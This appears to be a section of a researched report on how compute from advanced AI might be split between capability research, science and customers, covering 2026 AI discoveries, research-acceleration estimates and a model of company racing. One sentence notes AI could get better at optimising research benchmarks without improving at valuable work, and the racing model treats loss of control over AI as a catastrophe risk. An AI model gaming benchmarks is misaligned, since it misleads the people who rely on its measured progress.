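Delayed releases are weaker evidence, because companies may also delay releases for safety reasons. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Coding is also a poor test of where automation spreads first, since it is both an ordinary job and a large part of AI research. Rapid automation of bookkeeping or insurance claims would support Erdil and Barnett's view more clearly.

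Dean also predicts that in late 2027, experiments will take almost six times as much compute as the AI researchers who design them. Outsiders could check this if companies published more detailed accounts. If the researchers turned out to need more compute than their experiments, research labour would require a lot of compute after all, and his main reason for moving so many chips to experiments would be much weaker.

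## Would science and medicine get a large share?

Besides building stronger AI, the owner of an AGI-level system could use its chips to look for a cancer cure, a workable fusion reactor, a better battery material or a proof of a famous conjecture. But the discoveries AI made in 2026 took surprisingly few chips, and research that depends on laboratories or clinical trials may gain little from many more.

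### Cancer or tutoring

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in a post called *Abundant Intelligence* why the company wanted so many data centres. He wrote that 10 gigawatts of compute might let AI work out how to cure cancer, or provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. If compute ran short, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize". He said nobody wants to make that choice, so OpenAI should build more. He hoped eventually to produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

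Ten gigawatts would run about 9.2 million H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's fleet. That is nearly half of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and renting that much at the March 2026 price would cost about $190 billion a year.

The world has roughly 1.5 billion school and university students. Each could have about an hour and a half of tutoring a day if each of these chips could run ten AGI-level tutors, or nine minutes if each chip could run only one. Either way, the cost would be about $126 per student per year, which many families and governments could afford.

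There is no such calculation for cancer, because nobody knows how much thinking a cure would take or whether a lack of thinking is holding it back. Cancer is also many diseases, so the answers may differ between them.

OpenAI faced a small version of Altman's choice a year later. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about the motion of an ideal fluid, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then decided that the related Navier–Stokes problem was the most promising and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. Choosing the problem that looks closest to a solution is a sensible way to use scarce chips, but it could easily favour mathematics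 over medicine.

### What discoveries cost in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. About 10,000 of them worked at once and reached the answer 88 hours after the first agents started.

The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading released model. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million. The agents ran on a stronger internal model whose real cost is unknown.

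Even this effort used a small part of OpenAI's compute. Writing 300 billion tokens in 88 hours means producing about 950,000 per second. At the 200 to 1,000 tokens per second per H100-equivalent used earlier, that takes between 950 and 4,700 H100-equivalents, or at most 0.3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. (Reading long inputs would add to this.)

Other discoveries cost far less. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the work at 60 hours and about $100,000 at customer prices, which is about 0.001% of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter. The compute probably cost Anthropic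 less than $100,000, because customers pay several times what it costs.

The price may have been low partly because the target was easy. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics.

OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is as hard as solving problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result used on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which they estimate, very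 roughly, cost $100 to $1,000. The hardest proofs may have used more.

Physics calculations can take even less computing power. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day.

| Result in 2026 | Disclosed scale | Cost at public prices |
|---|---|---|
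| 50 physics calculations | One day or less of expert work each | Under $3 each |
| Ten long-open mathematical problems | Tokens needed to find the solutions | About $2,000 in total |
| 372 mathematical results | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute each | $100 to $1,000 each |
| Attack on HAWK | 60 hours | About $100,000 |
| Attack on a weakened form of AES, a standard cipher | One billion output tokens | About $100,000 |
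| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion output tokens | About $6.5 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | No figure for compute | Unknown |

The ten problems come from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published around the start of August. Even if the $2,000 was the cost of each problem, as Willison read it, the total would be only $20,000.

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it using Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed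 how much of Anthropic's compute he used. The proof's length is a poor guide to the total. At ten tokens a line, writing out the final version once would take 170 million tokens, about a sixth of what the AES attack used, so most of the compute probably went into searching for the proof.

### Failed attempts and training

These prices mostly leave out failures. When OpenAI announced the ten results, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). For customers, OpenAI's *building abundant intelligence* recommends measuring the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human oversight. By that measure, the October results cost more than they seem to.

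OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results, and it counts about 234 of those results (63%) as full solutions. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That is 17 times the price in the table, but still very little for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve.

The prices also exclude training, which could change the comparison more. OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes on August 28, four days before it started work on the problem, and replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. About a month earlier, Brown had said that the company had not yet solved any Millennium problems. The solution may have required a stronger model rather than more inference on the older one.

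So an owner who cared only about science might still put most of its chips into capability research at first. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this owner from one that wanted stronger AI for commercial reasons, since both would be training models and postponing the science.

Falling prices are another reason to wait. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that better chips and algorithms make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year. At a fourfold annual drop, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Delaying a $1 billion project by one year would save $750 million, so starting now makes sense only if having the answer a year earlier is worth more than that, as it would be for a cancer cure but for few theorems.

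Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AI could need much more compute, or that AI research could take up much of the new capacity. Either could make the saving smaller.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

Science would use a lot of chips if people found enough large problems to work on at once. Running a thousand efforts the size of the Navier–Stokes one simultaneously would take between 410,000 and 2 million H100-equivalents. The higher figure is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Mathematics, where answers are easy to check, could supply many of these problems.

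The limit may then become how quickly people can check and understand the results. Mythos took a week to find the AES attack, but two Anthropic researchers who weren't cryptographers needed nearly a month to be confident that it worked. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because they could run it. In October, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs so far, even those with a Lean certificate. Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to work out how its ideas can be used.

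Most science lacks anything like Lean. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Williams similarly raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding. An AGI-level system would by definition have closed much of this gap, but it couldn't tell by reasoning alone whether a new drug damages the liver, so somebody would still have to test it.

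### Laboratories, trials and construction

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, with three years of design and analysis and nine years of laboratory work and trials. If AI does the thinking s times faster,

total time = 3 ÷ s + 9 years

Making the thinking ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 9.3. Making it a thousand times faster cuts it to just over nine, so nearly all the extra compute is wasted. (These numbers are invented, but some waiting is unavoidable. A trial that asks whether patients are alive after five years takes at least five years.)

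Compute could help more by improving the choice of which drugs to test. If AI raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from, say, one in ten to one in five, trials using the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many drugs, although each would take as long to test as before.

This use of compute has limits too. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 compounds a month and each AI worker can suggest ten in that time. Ten workers are enough to keep it busy. A thousand workers would give it 10,000 suggestions to choose from, but choosing well depends on how accurately the AI can predict which will work. Better predictions often need more experimental data, and the supply of that data is limited by how fast the laboratory can test compounds.

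Fusion and materials research face similar delays. An AI might design a reactor in a week, but people or machines would still have to build it, run it and find out what breaks. Genewein and colleagues stress that law, regulation, and the form and scale of AI's interfaces with the physical world will matter as well as compute. They write that even AI far beyond human level would not necessarily be able to cure ageing or rearrange matter arbitrarily.

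These limits could loosen if robotic laboratories ran more experiments or regulators accepted simulations in place of some tests. A simulation of the human body good enough to replace early trials could use an enormous amount of compute. But somebody would first have to show with real patients that its predictions were reliable.

### How much an efficient economy would give science

Restrepo's model of production, in which AI eventually does some of every essential kind of work, has an extension that covers science. It is the most precise statement of how much compute science should get. Restrepo multiplies the economy's output by a level of technology, Z, which scientific work raises. Once AI can do all the scientific work, and human scientists contribute little by comparison,

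growth rate of technology = constant × compute used for science ÷ Z^β

where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 3, doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% improvement take eight times as much research.

For technology (Z) to grow at a steady rate, the compute used for science has to grow as fast as Z^β. So if compute grows at a rate g, technology grows at g ÷ β. Output grows at g + g ÷ β, because production uses both more compute and better technology. With β at 3 and compute growing 20% a year, technology grows by about 6.7% a year and output by about 27%.

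This growth is very fast, but it doesn't keep speeding up. If compute stopped growing, technology would improve more and more slowly. The result depends on Restrepo's assumption that the growth of compute is fixed in advance. If a richer economy bought more chips, which made it richer still, growth could keep speeding up until energy or something else ran short.

Restrepo also derives the share of compute that science should get in the long run:

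science's share = g ÷ (βρ + (1 + β) × γ × g)

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and γ is how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. With the same g and β, a ρ of 2% and a γ of 1, science gets 23% of compute. If γ is 2, the share falls to 12%, because people in the future will be rich anyway and there is less reason to sacrifice for them. If β is 1 and γ is 1, so that ideas are easier to find, it rises to 48%. (Only the formula is Restrepo's.)

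An economy with less technology than its research resources could support should give science more than this at first and then reduce the share. Such a gap would probably exist in the years just after AGI-level systems appear. For comparison, the United States spends about 3.5% of its output on research and development of all kinds.

The formula probably gives science too large a share in those early years. It assumes that AI can do all the work of science, including the experiments. If people still had to run the laboratories, extra compute would produce less science, and more of the compute should go to production. "Science" here also covers anything that raises productivity, from fusion to a better way to pack parcels.

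### Who would pay

Restrepo's planner counts everybody's gains from a discovery, but a company renting chips counts only what it can collect. Suppose a company rents Altman's 10 gigawatts for a year at $190 billion, estimates that it has a one in ten chance of curing cancer, and has to wait 12 years for trials. At 8% interest, a cure would have to bring in profits worth $4.8 trillion at the end of those 12 years for the company to break even on average. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a cure could well be worth that much to the public. But a patent holder would collect only part of that value, and only until the patent expired, while the tutoring company could charge its students every month.

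Mathematics is even harder to sell, because nobody can patent a theorem. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the $1 million Navier–Stokes prize, which would have covered less than a sixth of the proof's estimated cost. It presented the proof mainly as evidence of how fast its models were improving. In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Altman admits that the company began the effort after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. Publicity can justify spending on a few spectacular results, but it is unlikely to justify testing battery materials through a hundred failures.

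AI companies give some compute to science. OpenAI is offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. If each account is worth $200 a month, the offer comes to $240 million a year at list prices, or about 0.5% of the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

Public programmes are the obvious source of money for discoveries that nobody can sell, but so far they are small compared with what AI companies spend on compute. The US government launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The following month, the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million of initial investments, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute every three days in the third quarter of 2026.

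The department's planned machines are larger than one would expect from that sum. In October 2025, it announced Solstice, a system at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448. Together, the three would have about a sixth of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

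Governments could rent chips instead of owning them, or promise to buy a successful drug at a price that reflects its value to the public. A company would still have to pay for its own failures, but the promise would give it a reason to use its chips on a disease whose patients can't pay.

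## How much faster would AI advance if research got more compute?

A company that gives its chips to capability research instead of tutoring or drug discovery expects the extra compute to make its AI improve faster. How much faster depends on what else the research needs. It takes new ideas as well as chips to test them, and doubling one without the other may achieve little.

### Researchers and experiments

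Economists handle this sort of problem with a production function, a formula for how much a given mix of inputs will produce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one in which research effort comes from labour and experiment compute:

effort = (γ × compute^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labour^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can stand in for experiment compute. If σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either limits research progress, even with plenty of the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes compute^γ × labour^(1−γ).

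Labour can replace some experiments, because careful researchers choose better ideas and try them at small scale first. Sceptics reply that the ideas still have to work at full scale, and testing whether they do takes a lot of chips.

This disagreement matters much more once AI makes labour plentiful. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and a company starts with one unit of each.

| σ | Gain from doubling compute at the start | Effort after labour grows 1,000-fold | Gain from doubling compute then |
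|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | 32 | 41% |
| 2 | 46% | 266 | 3% |

At the start, doubling compute raises research effort by a third to a half, whatever σ is. Once AI labour is abundant, doubling compute either doubles research effort or barely changes it, depending on σ. Dean's forecast that experiments will take a growing share of compute in effect assumes that σ is below 1.

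More effort doesn't bring a proportional gain in speed, either. Whitfill and Wu write

pace of improvement = constant × A^φ × effort^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it falls below 1 if teams working in parallel duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5, twice the effort makes progress only 41% faster. The exponent φ is below 1 if each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

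### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the way AI companies have spent their money. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute. Compute became far cheaper over that time compared with researchers. If companies responded by switching heavily to compute, that would suggest compute can do much of what researchers do. The equation is

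ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + constant

and the estimate of σ is 2.58. When pay doubles compared with the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee.

But researchers may need to run experiments close in size to the best current models, which keep getting bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated their estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute. They got a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

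The same history can support both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the price of compute halves, researchers' pay stays the same, and a company starts using six times as much compute per researcher. It now spends three times as much on compute per researcher, so it seems to be switching readily to the cheaper input. But suppose the best models meanwhile come to need ten times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment then costs five times as much as before, and the company can run only 0.6 times as many per researcher. It is spending more on experiments even though each one has become more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without them.

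Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

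The speedup also depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand small tests with the same compute. An AI that was better than people at learning from small tests would therefore get more useful experiments out of the same compute, even if σ were low.

### Could progress feed itself?

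Some researchers expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an ever faster rate without more chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, this requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which they think is possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ alone to be greater than 1, which they find implausible because human researchers could then have set off the explosion by themselves.

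If labour and experiments can easily replace each other, an AI company could keep speeding up research with the chips it already uses for it. If they can't, the company would have to buy more chips for experiments or take them from other uses.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole loop from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to research. Progress accelerates by itself only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%. For example, if 10% better algorithms raised that rate by 5% directly and another 4% through more capable AI assistants, discoveries would come 9% faster. Because that is slightly less than the 10% improvement in algorithms, the growth rate would gradually fall. This could happen even if AI did all of the research.

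Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate of the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They find that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Based on companies' reports about their engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one. But they think the gain per point has been rising lately, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

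In Cunningham and colleagues' model, research could run short of experiment compute, chips to run AI researchers, data, or people for the tasks AI still can't do. Extra chips would help with only some of these shortages. They also warn that AI could get rapidly better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. A company might then greatly speed up its research but have less to sell than it expected.

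*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Tadepalli (2026) of the research institute GovAI, examines how AI adds to research labour. He points out that under the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That seems wrong, and the same objection applies to a huge number of mediocre AI copies. Tadepalli therefore separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each chip.

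If AI can do only some of the tasks, people have to do the rest, and this puts a ceiling on research:

greatest possible speed-up = (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited chips for running AI researchers raise research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the ceiling is around 370-fold. But a company would approach that ceiling only with enough chips, or efficient enough AI, to do all the automated work.

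A software-only explosion requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double both this ceiling and the supply of AI labour from a fixed set of chips. Tadepalli estimates that the ceiling would grow by 3.45 doublings and the labour supply by 1.07, which is barely enough. The inputs are so uncertain that the explosion happens in 49% of his simulations. It happens in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

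His model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. It assumes that the need for compute to run experiments never slows those researchers down. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate is close to right, 49% is too high.

### How the research share changes the timetable

Neither of these 2026 papers gives a date, but the economist Li Gan has a model that does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows a company through the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1 over this period, and has it advance at

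pace = productivity of research × √(research share × total compute)

The pace of research grows with the square root of research compute, so a company has to quadruple that compute to double its pace. The company's total compute doubles every six months, close to the recent rate at OpenAI and Anthropic. Productivity rises tenfold over the period because better AI makes research easier. If the share of compute going to research stays the same, capability is advancing about 28 times as fast by the end as at the start, so half of the progress comes in the last three months.

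If the company puts half of its compute into capability research, Gan has the takeoff period last 18 months. For any other constant share, the length T in months follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ research share) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

With the research share at 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828. Multiplying them and adding 1 gives 3.586, which is 2 to the power of 1.842, and 12 times 1.842 is 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays the end by only about four months.

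The delay is short because the company keeps adding chips. After six months, it has twice as many, so a quarter of the new total equals half of the old one. It also makes some progress in the meantime, so it ends up less than six months behind.

The same equations show what would happen if chips arrived more slowly. (Gan gives the 18 and 22.1 months, and the other figures follow from his equations.)

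| Research share | Compute doubles every six months | Compute doubles every year | Compute stays at its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.5 months | 18.8 months | 25.0 months |
| 50% | 18.0 months | 22.5 months | 31.7 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 28.7 months | 44.8 months |
| 10% | 28.2 months | 38.5 months | 70.8 months |

A company that already uses half of its compute for research would gain little by taking chips from customers. Raising research's share to 80% would save two and a half months. Near 50%, each extra percentage point saves about three days. But if a shortage of memory or electricity stopped the supply of new chips, cutting the share to 25% would add 13 months instead of four.

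*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how a lasting slowdown in compute growth would affect the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A one-time cut in the share of a company's compute that goes to research is milder, because research compute then starts growing again from the lower level.

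Gan's inputs are judgements made for a scenario, and he says the numbers are not estimates of any company's capabilities. The 18 months comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Gan assumes the square-root relationship, the growth of compute and the rise in research productivity. He does not separate experiments from AI researchers, so whether the square root is right depends on the disputed value of σ. If experiments were the only limit, the pace might rise in proportion to research compute. Halving research's share of compute would then lengthen the 18 months to 23.4, still a fairly modest delay.

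### Anthropic's faster progress

The best evidence on how fast AI research is speeding up is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on compute, staffing and model performance, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the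 true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

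A doubled pace of AI progress would mean that AI is speeding up researchers by well over a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast as before for the total pace to double. Cotra puts the likely figure at two to three times. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

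Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. To go two to three times as fast without extra experiments, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner. She therefore thinks the speed-up in researchers' work may now be about tenfold, though she calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

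This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Their test holds the supply of chips fixed, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to You's findings.

### How much credit compute deserves

Cotra's tenfold figure assumes that AI did all the work of speeding up the algorithms. But a company whose researchers suddenly had far more ideas would want more chips to test them. This is the objection in a forum post by Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

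software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive. Experiments become more valuable, so if chips cost the same as before, the company finds it profitable to double its research compute too. Software progress then doubles, since 2^0.55 (from researchers) × 2^0.45 (from compute) = 2. Without extra chips, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double software progress.

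By this calculation, 55% of the credit belongs to AI labour and 45% to compute. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, so dividing that share the same way leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration and moves 36% to compute. METR's statement about training compute doesn't resolve the objection, because a company can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow any faster.

For AI to get 80% of the joint credit, Anthropic would have had to add far fewer chips than the formula calls for. For example, if AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, research compute could have risen to only about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, instead of four times. That could have happened because extra chips were both very expensive and hard to get in 2026.

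Anthropic's accounts are rough evidence for METR's view. The share of compute spending that didn't go to serving paying customers rose from at least 62% in 2025 to at least 73% in the first half of 2026. If total compute stayed on its usual growth path, that shift would give research only about 18% more compute than it would otherwise have had. But not all of that share is research, and the accounts don't show whether Anthropic moved chips from training runs to experiments, which would support Tadepalli's view if the move were large enough.

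Interviews with staff suggest the opposite. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher who felt limited only by "ideas & compute" now that AI writes the code. That suggests an elasticity below 1. METR saw nothing likely to hold back further acceleration over the next year, including limits on compute for experiments, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

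Part of the dispute is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought chips for experiments because AI was producing more ideas to test, METR could reasonably credit the result to AI. But someone deciding where to put the next chip needs to know what would have happened without the extra compute, and Tadepalli's split is more useful for that. If that split is right, limiting research compute would also be a more effective way to slow progress.

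Both accounts could be wrong about what changed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread its pseudonymous author began in 2024, a comment on the METR findings points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled its pace in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared and before AI agents were good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance influenced the start of the acceleration, though it believes AI accounts for most of it now.

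### OpenAI's pretraining jump

OpenAI's data raise a similar question about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures the model's prediction errors, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast.

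A forum user replying in *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for this than AI speeding up research sevenfold. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied two years of ordinary human research to much larger training runs, the loss would drop steeply without any help from AI. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

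If gw is right, compute explains much of the faster fall in loss here too, but a company can catch up on postponed training runs only once. After that, the loss would go back to falling more slowly.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two general capability indices also lack the break seen in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). METR's tentative explanation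 is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model can therefore improve sharply at predicting text without improving as sharply at the tasks people give it.

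## How does rivalry between companies change the division?

A company racing others has two extra reasons to use its chips for capability research. If it reaches the next level of AI first, it may win customers and investors who would otherwise go to a rival. And if its haste makes a disaster more likely, other people bear most of the added risk.

### A race between three companies

Gan turns this into a game between three companies, each with its own chips and models. Each company picks a research share at the start of the takeoff period and keeps it to the end. Another 5% of its compute goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. Each company tries to maximise

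payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (basic value + prize × chance of winning it)

Companies compete for commercial leadership, which is worth three times a company's basic value. Each month of head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%, so a company one year ahead of both its rivals wins 55% of the time, instead of one time in three if all three were level.

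The catastrophe, a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, would wipe out all three payoffs, whichever company caused it. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends longer at each dangerous level, but with Gan's numbers the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra time raises it.

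Suppose one of the three companies considers finishing a month later. The delay itself would reduce its payoff by 0.25%, and its lower chance of winning the prize would reduce it by another 2.5%. Everyone would be more likely to survive, but the improvement would be only a third of what it would be if all three waited. The company therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by at least 8.25% of its current value. If the three waited together, none would fall behind the others, and an improvement of 0.25% would be enough, the same as for a company with no rivals.

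Gan compares the race with a common rule, meaning one research share that binds all three companies and maximises their combined payoff.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

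### What 69 months would mean

The common rule would nearly halt capability research. With 69 months, the arrival formula from the previous section gives a research share of 0.06%. A company with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would start by using about 1,000 of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for capability research.

After four years, the company would have made only about an eighth of the takeoff period's gain in capability. Half of the gain would come in the last five months. The company can finish because its compute doubles every six months, which gives it almost 2,900 times as many chips by the end. If it had the same number of chips throughout, finishing with a 0.06% share would take about 76 years.

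Companies would also be very tempted to exceed a share this small. A company that secretly used 1% would finish in 46 months, almost two years before the others. Because companies already disagree about which jobs count as research, a difference of one percentage point could be hard to spot.

### What the model assumes

The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 50% research share are inputs. Gan took the first two from the AI Futures Project's worked example and then chose how much a head start matters so that racing companies would pick 50%. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to give half of their compute to research, but it can't show that rivalry would make them do so.

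The assumed value of a head start affects the results about how racing companies react, but not the results for the common rule or for a race without a prize. If a head start mattered half as much, the racing companies would put 8% of their compute into research and take 29 months. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95%, the most possible after safety research, and finish in under 15 months.

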